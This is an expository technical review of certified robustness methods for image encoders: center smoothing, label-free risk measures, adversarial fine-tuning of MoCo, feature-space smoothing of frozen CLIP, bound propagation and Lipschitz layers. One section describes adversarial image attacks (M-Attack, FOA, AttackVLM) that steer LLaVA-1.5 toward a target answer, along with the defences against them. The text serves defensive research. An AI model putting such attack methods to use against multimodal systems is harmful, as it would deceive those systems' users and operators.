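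Center smoothing gave a tighter bound than the mean at every size of change Kumar and Goldstein tried on networks that reconstruct small images. At ε = 2σ, the bound for the mean was 19.0 on MNIST's handwritten digits and 37.7 on CIFAR-10. But these networks output whole images, which can have a length of up to 55 on CIFAR-10, and the bound for the mean has to allow for the most extreme output possible. Normalized embeddings have a length of one, which removes most of that disadvantage, so the result doesn't carry over to them.

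Center smoothing is also slow. Each certificate took one to three minutes on a single graphics card, and step 1 compares each of the 10,000 outputs with every other. A faster version picks about 30 candidate centres and compares only those with the rest, which cuts the number of comparisons from 100 million to 300,000. The chance that none of the 30 lies in the best ball is about one in a billion. Serving the smoothed encoder without certificates avoids the million copies in step 3, but still requires running the encoder thousands of times for each query.

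### A test on self-supervised encoders

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied center smoothing to encoders trained without labels. Six used ResNet50, a standard convolutional network: MoCo v2, a variant of MoCo trained with altered negative examples, SimCLR v2, SimSiam, PixPro and AMDIM. Two others, MAE and MoCo v3, used transformers. For comparison, they also included a ResNet50 trained with labels.

They measure how far an embedding has moved by the share of pairs of unaltered images whose embeddings are closer together than that distance. They call this share a quantile and compute it from 10,000 images in PASS, a collection of photographs without people. Even a quantile of 0.1% isn't obviously safe, because in a collection of 10,000 images the average embedding has ten others within that distance.

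A ten-step attack moved the typical MoCo v2 embedding farther from its original than the embeddings of 99% of pairs of unrelated photographs are from each other. Only PixPro and MAE did noticeably better, at 86% and 69%. After 50 steps, every standard encoder was at 99.9%.

Quantiles don't show whether an embedding ends up near a different image, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska defined two further measures:

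- The *breakaway risk* is the probability that the worst permitted change to an image brings its embedding closer to that of another, randomly chosen image than to its own original.
- The *overlap risk* concerns a pair of images that an attacker disguises as each other. It is the probability that the disguised version of the second is closer to the first original than the disguised version of the first is.

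Neither measure needs labels, but neither is a certificate. Both depend on finding the worst change, which Petrov and Kwiatkowska approximated with attacks, so the true risks may be higher. For the overlap risk, the attack took ten steps of 0.001 from a random starting point, so it could move each pixel by at most 0.01 from that point, although changes of up to 0.05 from the original image were permitted.

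No encoder did best on every measure. SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk, 0.039%, and AMDIM the highest, 0.414%, but AMDIM also had the lowest overlap risk of the ResNet50 encoders, 34%, compared with 92% for MoCo v2. The breakaway risks are small because each is the chance for a single random image. At MoCo v2's rate of 0.254%, about 25 out of 10,000 images would be closer to the altered image than its own original is. None of the 1,000 attacked images had its original as its nearest neighbour.

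Cosine similarity can make an attack on MAE look more successful than it is. After five steps of an attack towards a target image, the typical cosine between the embeddings of the disguised image and its target was 0.99, but the distance between them was still 81% of its starting value. MAE embeddings probably all share a large common component, like the vector (10, 10) in the earlier example.

### What label-free fine-tuning changed

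Petrov and Kwiatkowska then trained MoCo v2 for ten more passes through ImageNet, adding attacked images to the usual training examples. They made three versions, each trained without labels on a different kind of attack. The first kind pushes an image's embedding towards another image's, the second pushes it away from the original embedding, and the third maximizes MoCo's contrastive training loss. Petrov and Kwiatkowska later did the same with MoCo v3. In the table, impersonation means the share of cat and dog images that fooled a linear probe after a ten-step attack.

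| Encoder | Probe accuracy | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Impersonation | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.4% | 0.254% | 91.8% | 62.8% | 0.563 |
| with targeted attacks | 60.2% | 0.049% | 0.0% | 60.1% | 0.730 |
| with untargeted attacks | 59.9% | 0.001% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 0.752 |
| with attacks on the loss | 57.2% | 0.000% | 0.0% | 54.6% | 0.776 |
| MoCo v3 | 68.6% | 0.230% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 0.132 |
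| with targeted attacks | 67.9% | 0.406% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 0.314 |
| with untargeted attacks | 66.5% | 0.401% | 5.7% | 75.1% | 0.306 |
| with attacks on the loss | 65.3% | 0.285% | 4.4% | 76.0% | 0.385 |

For MoCo v2, every measure of robustness improved, but probe accuracy fell. The overlap risks were probably zero partly because the attack was short. Untargeted attacks of ten steps barely moved the fine-tuned embeddings, but attacks of 50 steps moved them to the 75%, 30% and 3% quantiles, in the order of the table.

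Two kinds of certificate support the claim that fine-tuning helped. One is a representation certificate from center smoothing, computed with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each of 200 images. The bounds for the fine-tuned versions fall at lower quantiles than the bounds for the original MoCo v2, so the fine-tuned versions' embeddings are provably more stable. However, Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't state the size of image change, ε, that the bounds cover, so a client could use the results to rank the encoders but not as guarantees.

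The other is a label certificate. Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear probe on noisy images, applied ordinary randomized smoothing to the encoder and probe together, and measured certified accuracy on 200 ImageNet images. The fine-tuned versions had higher certified accuracy than MoCo v2 at every radius, and three times as high at a radius of 0.935. The largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, so an image certified at 0.935 must get the correct label on practically all of its copies. Few images are likely to meet that standard, so the threefold difference may rest on a small number of the 200, and the advantage at the other radii is better evidence.

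The average certified radius summarizes the same label certificates. The paper prints it as a percentage, 56.31% for MoCo v2, and lists it among the measures that need no labels. But the appendix describes it as the average radius over correctly classified images, which is an ℓ2 distance in pixel space and depends on labels. The 56.31% is therefore most naturally read as 0.563, as in the table above, which puts all the printed values below the 0.95 ceiling. Leaving out misclassified images can make an encoder that gets only the easy ones right look more robust than it is, but here the full curves of certified accuracy support the same conclusion.

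The MoCo v3 results show why none of these numbers should be treated as a general measure of safety. Fine-tuning more than doubled the model's average certified radius and lowered its accuracy by at most 3.3 points, but it also raised the success rate of impersonation attacks from 52% to at least 75%. These results are compatible because the certificates cover ℓ2 changes to the input of a smoothed classifier, while the impersonation attack made ℓ∞ changes to images that the encoder processed without smoothing. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that the learning rate was too low for fine-tuning to take full effect, but they leave open whether transformers are harder to protect this way.

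## Can a large pretrained encoder be certified without retraining it?

Petrov and Kwiatkowska improved MoCo's certificates by changing the encoder's weights, which can cause problems for software that already depends on the encoder. For example, a multimodal language model is trained to use the embeddings of a particular image encoder, and developers may have to retrain it if that encoder changes. Xia and colleagues therefore leave the encoder's weights unchanged. Their method, Feature-Space Smoothing, averages the embeddings of noisy copies of an image, as Pautov and colleagues do, but gives each image its own guarantee, based on how much the encoder's embedding of that image changes under noise. Two added networks, one before the encoder and one after it, make the embeddings less sensitive to the noise.

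### From noise to a guaranteed cosine

Let f be an encoder whose embeddings have length one, and let g be its smoothed version, the mean of f over noisy copies with standard deviation σ. For an image x, take the cosine similarity between f(x) and the embedding of each noisy copy. Xia and colleagues rescale the average to run from 0 to 1 and call the result the Gaussian robustness score:

S = (1 + mean cosine) / 2.

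Their theorem gives a lower bound for every altered image x′ within ℓ2 distance ε of x:

cos(g(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

The proof reuses the argument behind label certificates.

1. Hold f(x) fixed, and give any image t the score (1 + cos(f(t), f(x)))/2, which lies between 0 and 1. The average score over the noisy copies of x is S.
2. When an attacker shifts the image by ε, a label with a share p of the vote keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). The same limit holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, because the worst case is still a flat boundary with scores of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The average score over the noisy copies of x′ is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ).
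3. Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns the average score back into an average cosine. Since every embedding has length one, that average equals the dot product of g(x′) and f(x).
4. The cosine between g(x′) and f(x) is this dot product divided by the length of g(x′). That length is at most one, so the division can't lower a positive number, and the bound carries over to the cosine.

Step 4 fails if the bound is negative, because dividing a negative number by a length below one makes it more negative. Xia and colleagues state the theorem without this restriction, and the first version of their paper, from January 2026, includes average bounds as low as −0.13. A negative bound holds for the dot product but not for the cosine. This doesn't affect their main measure, which is the largest ε at which the guaranteed cosine is still 0.5:

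R = σ (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), where Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674.

If σ is 0.5 and the mean cosine is 0.9, then S is 0.95, Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.645, and the radius is 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.49. At a mean cosine of 0.5 the radius is zero, because the noise alone lowers the mean cosine to the minimum allowed. The table shows other cases at the same σ.

| Mean cosine under noise | S | Guaranteed cosine at ε = 0.25 | Radius for a cosine of 0.5 |
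|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Measuring S for each image gives a considerably stronger guarantee than the general bound on the mean. At σ = 0.5, that bound allows an attack of size 0.25 to move any smoothed embedding by up to 0.39. For an image with a mean cosine of 0.9, it would guarantee a dot product with f(x) of only 0.51, while the theorem guarantees 0.75. The general bound is weaker because it must also hold when the encoder's outputs on an image's noisy copies are split evenly between two opposite embeddings, which a high S rules out.

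The cosine bound is still pessimistic. In the worst case of step 2, every noisy copy's embedding is either f(x) or its exact opposite. As the attacker shifts the image, the mean of these embeddings gets shorter, but it points along f(x) until the opposite embeddings outnumber the others. Its cosine with f(x) therefore stays at 1 long after the bound has fallen. A sharper proof might give larger radii for the same encoder.

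### Estimating the score

The theorem requires the exact value of S, which Xia and colleagues estimate by averaging over 10,000 noisy copies. They give a lower confidence bound only for the ordinary smoothed classifier they compare against, and neither the theorem nor its proof in the appendix allows for sampling error. Their published radii are therefore estimates and lack the known error rate of Cohen and colleagues' certificates.

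Hoeffding's inequality would give a simple correction. With 10,000 copies, the true S is at most 0.019 below the average, with 99.9% confidence. In the example above, this lowers S from 0.95 to 0.931 and the radius from 0.49 to 0.41. With the 1,000 copies used in the paper's first version, the radius would fall to 0.28. An inequality that also used the observed spread of the scores would usually reduce the radius less.

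The correction matters most for the largest guarantees. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies had the same embedding as the clean image, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that S is at least 0.9993, which limits Φ⁻¹(S) to about 3.2. A plain average would put S at exactly 1, which would give an infinite radius.

### The denoiser and the feature mapper

Large pretrained encoders generally haven't learned to handle heavy Gaussian noise, so their scores are low. Increasing σ doesn't solve this, because the extra noise lowers S. In the paper's first version, doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 raised an unaided CLIP encoder's average radius only from 0.31 to 0.33.

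Xia and colleagues' add-on module, which they now call the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, has two parts. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the encoder processes it, as others had already done with classifiers. A feature mapper then corrects the embedding for the remaining noise. The proof still holds because the denoiser, encoder and mapper together are just another function of the noisy image, although the program must scale the mapper's output back to length one before averaging. The target remains f(x), the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, so a high score also means that the smoothed embeddings can replace the original ones.

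Three losses train the denoiser:

- The denoising model's own training loss keeps it working as a denoiser.
- A reconstruction loss penalizes differences in pixel values between the cleaned copy and the original image.
- A robustness loss rewards a high cosine between the embeddings of the cleaned copy and the original.

Good denoising alone wouldn't guarantee a high S, because two images with similar pixels can have very different embeddings. The robustness loss therefore optimizes S directly.

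The mapper stacks three blocks that each add a small correction to the embedding. It takes the noise level as an input, so it can make larger corrections when there is more noise. Its training also uses a robustness loss, a loss that matches the mean and standard deviation of each embedding dimension to those of clean embeddings, and a loss that penalizes any correction when the noise level is zero. The last two keep the embeddings in a form that later software can use. As printed in the first version, the training objectives add the cosine to quantities that the program minimizes, which would lower it, so the actual training presumably used its negative.

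The program trains the denoiser first and then the mapper, using eight noisy copies of each image and no labels. "Without retraining" applies only to the encoder, whose weights never change; the module still has to be trained. In the first version of the paper, Xia and colleagues used a large diffusion model, run for a single step, as the denoiser. They also tried a small U-Net with about 43.7 million parameters, and the revised paper's figures for attacks on language models match their U-Net results.

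### Results for embeddings and labels

For the revised paper, Xia and colleagues froze the encoders CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are later models that also learn by matching images with text. The training set had 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes, and the test set had 2,500 from the same classes.

At σ = 0.5, the module raised CLIP's average certified radius from 0.101 to 0.455. By the formula, an image with a radius of 0.101 has a mean cosine of about 0.62 under noise, and one with 0.455 has about 0.89. This is a large improvement, but the first version reported an increase in average radius from 0.33 to 0.89 at the same noise level, based on only 100 ImageNet images. I would rely on the later figures, which use 25 times as many images and ten times as many noisy copies of each.

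The test also favours the module, because the module was trained on the same classes. A company that serves an encoder to unknown clients would need to know how the module performs on those clients' images. The first version's training set was more varied, with natural, medical and cartoon images.

To certify a decision based on the embedding, Xia and colleagues replace the threshold of 0.5 with the cosine γ at which that decision could change:

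r = σ (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

CLIP's clean accuracy on the 50 ImageNet classes is 95.9%. Its certified accuracy is 86.7% at radius 0 and 72.6% at radius 0.5. Accuracy drops 9 points at radius 0, even without an attack, because the noise alone might have moved some images' embeddings past γ. These figures are close to those for ordinary randomized smoothing of the whole classifier, although only the ordinary smoothing figures allow for sampling error.

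It isn't clear that these label certificates come from the certificates on CLIP's embeddings. The paper also reports a certified accuracy of 50% at a radius of 1.00. With σ = 0.5, that radius requires Φ⁻¹(S) to be at least 2, and so a mean cosine of at least 0.954, even if the label tolerates a 90-degree rotation of the embedding (γ = 0). An image with that mean cosine would have a certified radius of at least 0.66 for keeping its cosine at or above 0.5. In the paper's embedding results, at most 9.2% of images reach that radius, so the rest of the 50% can't have been certified through their embeddings.

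The most likely explanation is that Xia and colleagues measured S on the output of the classification layer. They discuss smoothing at the deepest layer, and the theorem holds there too because it applies to any output vector. A classification layer discards much of the variation in the embedding, so its output can be far more stable. If they measured S there, the 72.6% is valid for one classifier, apart from the missing sampling correction, but other systems that use the encoder couldn't rely on it. Measuring at different layers would then partly explain why 37% of images have a certified embedding at radius 0.5 while 73% have a certified label.

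### Matching photographs to captions

The retrieval test uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several human-written captions each. CLIP embeds an image and all the candidate captions, then returns the captions whose embeddings are most similar to the image's. Certified rates fall much faster in retrieval than in classification. At σ = 0.25, CLIP's rate falls to 9.3% at a radius of 0.5.

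Xia and colleagues attribute this to small margins. Suppose the image's embedding has a cosine of a with the right caption and b with a wrong one, and the two captions have a cosine of ρ with each other. The wrong caption can overtake the right one only if the image's embedding turns until its cosine with its starting direction is at most

γ = √(1 − (a − b)² / (2 − 2ρ)).

With a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and ρ = 0.7, γ is about 0.998, so rotating the image embedding by 3.7 degrees is enough to change the retrieved caption. The method can then certify the retrieval, even at radius 0, only if the mean cosine under noise is above 0.998. When there are many candidate captions, the one with the highest γ determines this threshold.

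This explains why the certified rates fall, but it makes the 9.3% figure hard to believe. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires Φ⁻¹(S) to exceed Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) by 2. Even if γ were only 0.9, the noisy embeddings would need a mean cosine of about 0.9997 with the clean one, which is an angle of about 1.3 degrees. In the first version's tests at this noise level, an average image had a mean cosine of about 0.995 when the module was used. A few images might have much higher cosines, but nearly one in ten seems too many when most captions have close rivals.

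A proper confidence bound would remove many of these certificates. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, Φ⁻¹(S) can't exceed 3.2, so at σ = 0.25 a retrieval can be certified at radius 0.5 only if γ is at most 0.77. A retrieval with a closer rival can't be certified at that radius, however stable the encoder is.

The retrieval results are also odd because CLIP's certified top-5 rate at a radius of 0.125 is lower than its top-1 rate, although a caption that stays in first place also stays among the first five. A looser bound for the top-5 rate could cause this, since the appendix derives the exact value of γ only for first place. The clean retrieval figures are identical at every noise level, so they seem to come from the original encoder without smoothing. This test suggests that retrieval is much harder to certify than classification, but I wouldn't rely on the individual percentages.

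### Attacks on multimodal language models

Xia and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open language model that receives images through a CLIP encoder, against M-Attack, FOA and AttackVLM. Each attack alters an image so that its embedding resembles that of a chosen target. In the classification test, LLaVA had to identify 500 images from ten ImageNet classes, and the attacker wanted it to answer "shark" every time. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

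| Encoder | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.2% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Smoothed | 66.2% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| Smoothed, with denoiser | 70.6% | 76.2% | 75.2% |
| Smoothed, with mapper | 70.4% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Smoothed, with both | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.0% |

Smoothing alone accounts for most of the gain. The denoiser and the mapper each add only 4 to 6 points, but together they add 17 to 19. With both, LLaVA answered "shark" for only 0.2% of the attacked images. In image captioning, smoothing with the full module raised LLaVA's accuracy under FOA from 1% to 65%. The first version, which used the diffusion model as its denoiser, reached 87%.

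These are good results against strong attacks, but the certificates don't cover attacks this large. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 16/255. On a 224 by 224 image, such a change can have an ℓ2 size of about 24, roughly fifty times CLIP's average certified radius of 0.455.

The LLaVA experiments also average far fewer noisy copies than the certificates require. The first version used four copies per image, and the revised paper recommends eight as practical. In its timing test, one copy took 0.53 seconds per image, eight took 0.89 and 64 took 4.04. Smoothing just the encoder takes less compute than smoothing all of LLaVA, because only the encoder processes every copy. But an average of eight embeddings is a rough estimate of the theorem's smoothed embedding, and it changes between runs.

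In the first version, doubling the attack's limit to 32/255 reduced the smoothed model's accuracy under FOA to 35.2%, and the attacker got the target answer for 24.2% of the images. This protection is empirical, so a better attack might also do more damage within the original limit.

Xia and colleagues compare their method with FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP made more robust by adversarial training. Smoothing did better in most tests and lost less accuracy on clean images. On multiple-choice questions about images, LLaVA's clean accuracy stayed at 54% with smoothing but fell to 49% with FARE and 38% with TeCoA. The cosine was a poor predictor of success across different encoders. In the first version's captioning test, TeCoA's embeddings under FOA had an average cosine of 0.674 with their clean versions, and LLaVA captioned 21% of the images correctly. With the smoothed CLIP encoder,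 the cosine was slightly lower, at 0.652, but LLaVA captioned 87% correctly. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had already shifted TeCoA's embeddings away from those LLaVA was trained on.

A change within the certified radius could still affect what LLaVA writes, because the certificate limits how much the embedding's direction can change but not how the language model responds to that change. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates for decisions require a rule based on cosine similarity and may not cover open-ended text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that certification suits individual components such as the image encoder, and that certifying a multimodal model end to end remains difficult.

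### Other frozen encoders

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* also certifies a frozen encoder, in this case against an attacker who alters a classifier's labelled examples. It uses Pautov and colleagues' Lipschitz bound. The program tries every set of examples the attacker could alter and shifts their distances from the test image's embedding by the maximum the bound allows. It then discards the largest and smallest distances in each class and checks whether another class could win. If seven of a class's ten examples are altered, there are 120 sets to try.

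The Lipschitz bound requires no retraining or measurement, but it doesn't ensure that the smoothed embeddings remain useful. The noise reduced accuracy in these experiments too, and adding a diffusion denoiser recovered some of the lost accuracy.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead certifies the answers of large image-text models. It sorts the responses into categories, such as harmful and harmless, or into a fixed set of robot actions. It then certifies that the category won't change, which is a label certificate for the whole system.

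Xia and colleagues certified only encoders trained with captions. Meta's widely used DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised in the strict sense because they learn from images alone, but nobody appears to have published a representation certificate for either by October 2026. The closest work is empirical. *Beyond Classification* (2025) placed a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2 and attacked it on tasks including depth estimation and image retrieval. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how far ordinary image changes move the embeddings of several large encoders. It found limited robustness, which fine-tuning could improve, and left adversarial changes to future work.

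Xia and colleagues' theorem could be applied to DINOv2, but someone would have to measure S for its embeddings, probably with a denoiser trained for the purpose, and report the typical cosine between unrelated images. If an encoder's embeddings share a large common component, as MAE's probably do, noise barely changes their cosines and S is high. The certified radius would then be large even if two unrelated photographs typically had a cosine of 0.5 or more.

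## Can an encoder be bounded without random sampling?

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee only for the encoder's average output over noisy copies of an image, and estimating that average takes many runs of the encoder. Two other methods use no noise. Bound propagation takes a trained encoder and calculates a limit on how far its embedding can move when the image changes slightly. The Lipschitz method builds a new encoder from layers that can't increase distances, so its developer knows the bound before training starts.

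### Bounding a two-pixel encoder

A toy encoder is enough to show how bound propagation works. It takes an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes two hidden values and then a two-number embedding:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)
a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3)
h = (a₁ − a₂, a₁ + a₂)

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The image (0.5, 0.5) has hidden values 0.1 and 0.3 and the embedding (−0.2, 0.4). Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

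The simplest form of bound propagation, interval bounds, computes the range of every value from the ranges of the values before it. The sum inside the first ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so a₁ lies between 0 and 0.3. In the same way, a₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The first coordinate of the embedding, a₁ − a₂, therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

These limits are correct but too wide. The first coordinate can reach 0.2 only if a₁ is 0.3 and a₂ is 0.1. But a₁ is 0.3 only when both pixels are 0.6, and a₂ is 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.4, so the two can't happen together. Interval bounds don't account for a₁ and a₂ depending on the same pixels.

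CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of this dependence by bounding each value with a linear formula in the pixels. Since a₂ is always positive here, it equals x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 exactly. The input to the first ReLU, call it s, can be positive or negative, so CROWN encloses that ReLU between two straight lines. Over the range from −0.1 to 0.3, ReLU(s) is never above 0.75(s + 0.1) and never below s. Substituting the upper line into a₁ − a₂ gives

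first coordinate ≤ −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.9,

which is at most 0.05, when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.6. The table compares the two methods with the exact answer. The last column is the largest Euclidean distance from the original embedding that each pair of ranges allows.

| Method | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Bound on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.5 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.57 |
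| CROWN | −0.4 to 0.05 | 0.2 to 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Exact | −0.4 to 0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.28 |

Both methods give looser bounds as the network gets deeper. The last layer of the toy encoder turns a pair (u, v) into (u − v, u + v), which multiplies every distance by √2 but doubles the width of an interval. Ten such layers would multiply distances by 32 and interval widths by 1,024. CROWN would lose no accuracy on these layers because it combines linear steps exactly. It loses accuracy only at ReLUs whose input could have either sign, where the gap between its two lines grows in proportion to the width of the input range. In a deep network, the looseness from early layers widens the ranges in later ones, so more ReLUs have inputs that could have either sign, and the gap at each of them is larger.

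The bound also gets looser as the embedding gains coordinates. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.25, the bound on the distance is 0.35 for two coordinates, 2.5 for 100 and 6.9 for 768. Few altered images could push every coordinate to its limit at once, but a bound computed from a separate range for each coordinate has to allow for it. Two embeddings of norm one are never more than 2 apart, so a bound above 2 gives no information about them.

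### Verifying a contrastive encoder

Wang and Liu avoid the problem of long embeddings because their instance-level guarantee only requires the verifier to find a lower bound for one number. To check whether an altered version of image x could pass for another image z, they add one linear layer to the encoder. Its weights are the embedding of x minus the embedding of z, after scaling both to length one. The layer's single output is positive exactly when the altered image's embedding is more similar to that of x than to that of z.

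In the toy example, let z be the image (0.5, 0.7), whose embedding is (0.2, 0.4). The altered image is more similar to x than to z as long as the first coordinate of its embedding is negative, which holds for all changes smaller than 0.1 per pixel. At exactly 0.1, the attacker can reach (0.5, 0.6), whose embedding is midway between those of x and z. CROWN can prove the guarantee for changes of up to 0.083 per pixel, and interval bounds can prove it for changes of up to 0.05.

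The program finds the certified radius by binary search. It runs the verifier at one perturbation size, then tries a larger size if the proof succeeds or a smaller one if it fails. About 20 runs determine the radius to within a millionth.

Wang and Liu used CROWN and a slower successor, β-CROWN, which can split an undecided ReLU into two cases, one for positive inputs and one for negative. In the toy example, this would give the exact radius of 0.1. β-CROWN also adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, and they get tighter the longer it runs.

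Their encoders were small, with two to four convolutional layers, one linear layer, and at most about 0.9 million parameters, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet50. They trained the encoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some with ordinary SimCLR and others with RoCL, which adds adversarially altered images to contrastive training. One of their tests on MNIST shows how much the choice of verifier matters. An attack generated each comparison image z, using larger changes than those the certificate had to cover. The "Base" network has about 81,000 parameters and "CNN-A" about 165,000.

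| Encoder | Adversarial training up to | Change tested | Attack failed | β-CROWN proof | CROWN proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 0.1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| CNN-A | none | 0.1 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Base | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CNN-A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 98% | 42% |
| CNN-A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 85% | 3% |

The encoders with ordinary training mostly fail because they aren't robust, which no verifier could fix. In the last row, the attack never succeeded, but CROWN could prove the guarantee for only 3% of the pairs. β-CROWN proved it for 85%, so most of CROWN's failures came from loose bounds. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the share CROWN could prove fell from 95% for a network with two convolutional layers to 84% for one with four. It was 81% for a wider two-layer network, so width matters as well as depth.

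β-CROWN had three minutes per image in these tests. Computing a radius takes many runs, and even with a limit of 0.3 seconds per search step, β-CROWN needed 922 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image with five comparison images. CROWN needed 3.7 seconds. The radii were almost the same, because β-CROWN had too little time to improve its bounds, so Wang and Liu used CROWN for their main results.

For the largest encoder, trained against changes of up to 4.4/255, radii were computed for 500 CIFAR-10 images and averaged over 20 comparison images for each. About 90% of these averages were between 0.044 and 0.093, clustering around 0.07, or 18 grey levels per colour value. Clear pictures tended to have larger radii than unclear ones. For example, a blurred deer had a much smaller radius than a sharply visible dog.

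A radius of 18 grey levels is large by the standards of classifier certification, but the guarantee is easy to satisfy because the comparison images are usually quite different. Averaging also hides the nearest comparison image, which is the easiest to imitate.

The length of the embedding made little difference. The average radius rose slightly as Wang and Liu increased the length from 50 to 150 numbers, then stayed about level up to 250. This fits the explanation above, since a single weighted sum doesn't accumulate slack the way a set of separate ranges does.

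All these results use the deterministic form of the guarantee, not the probabilistic one that Wang and Liu added in *RVCL*. (REaaS, the encoder service mentioned earlier, uses CROWN too, but to help clients certify their own classifiers.)

### Does the encoder's radius limit the classifier's?

Wang and Liu also argue that an encoder's radius for any pair of images is an upper limit on the label radius of a classifier built on it. Intuitively, an attacker who wants to change the label can imitate whichever image of the other class is easiest, while the encoder's radius concerns one specified image, which may be harder to imitate.

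The proof uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest of many random draws. Take an image x and a set of images from the other class, and measure how dissimilar each one's embedding is to that of x. A classical theorem states that the extreme value of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can follow only three families of distribution. Dissimilarity can't fall below zero, which leaves one of the three, the reverse Weibull family. The chance that an altered image still counts as x is then

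exp(−((1 − c)/s)^α),

where c is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of x, and s and α come from fitting the curve to the closest images. Wang and Liu fit one such curve for the classifier, which has to deal with all the other images, and another for the encoder and one particular image z. The encoder's curve is never lower. They then use a formula that converts a higher probability into a larger radius.

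The argument depends on strong assumptions. It requires many independent comparison images, but the main experiments used only ten for each image. It also assumes that the classifier's confidence follows the fitted curve, but a real linear probe's boundary can lie elsewhere. In the toy example, the encoder's radius for x and z is 0.1. A probe with its boundary at 0.15 on the first coordinate labels both images correctly, but an attacker has to change a pixel of x by 0.175 to change its label. This makes the classifier's radius larger than the encoder's, which the theorem should rule out.

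The last step of the proof is also weak because the formula, which comes from work on randomized smoothing, only gives a minimum for the radius. A higher minimum for the encoder doesn't show that its true radius is larger.

The measurements agree with the claim. On both datasets, the encoder's average radius was larger than the classifier's at every strength of adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 it was about ten times as large. Both radii increased with the strength of training, as did the classifier's accuracy under attack. Wang and Liu trained the linear layer on unaltered images, so these gains must come from the encoder. They report no correlation coefficients, and they released models for only four training strengths of the main network on each dataset. These four encoders were trained in nearly the same way, so they can't show whether the radius would correctly rank encoders trained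 differently.

Even if the theorem held in general, it would not protect a client, because an upper limit of 0.07 on the label radius still allows a radius of 0.001.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

The Lipschitz method uses one number to bound the whole encoder instead of analyzing each image. A linear layer stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never increases distances. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the linear layers therefore gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the encoder.

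For the toy encoder, this method gives the exact bound, which is tighter than CROWN's. Each of the encoder's two layers stretches distances by a factor of √2, so the product is 2. Changing both pixels by 0.1 is an ℓ2 change of 0.14, which can move the embedding by at most 0.28.

In real networks the product is usually far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Together the layers leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their norms is 100. The error compounds with depth. Fifty layers with a norm of 1.5 each give a product of about 640 million, which makes the certified radius practically zero.

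Computing the Lipschitz constant more accurately wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because ordinary training isn't designed to make it small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 eliminated that lead. The other classifier, built to have a small Lipschitz constant, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

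Developers therefore usually design every layer to have a constant of at most 1, so that the whole network does too. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- A penalty during training pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all lengths. The penalty only brings the matrix close to orthogonal, so the limit isn't strict.
- A formula computes the weights from unrestricted parameters in such a way that the layer can never exceed the limit. For example, it can divide a matrix by its spectral norm.
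- The training algorithm starts with orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

One design of the second kind, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), also appears in the image encoder described below. In its simplest form, with a single hidden unit and weight vector w, it computes

x − (2/‖w‖²) · w · ReLU(w·x + b).

When the ReLU is inactive, the layer returns x unchanged. When it is active, the layer reflects x in a plane. Both operations preserve the distance between inputs, and they give the same output on the plane where the ReLU switches on, so the layer can't increase the distance between any two inputs.

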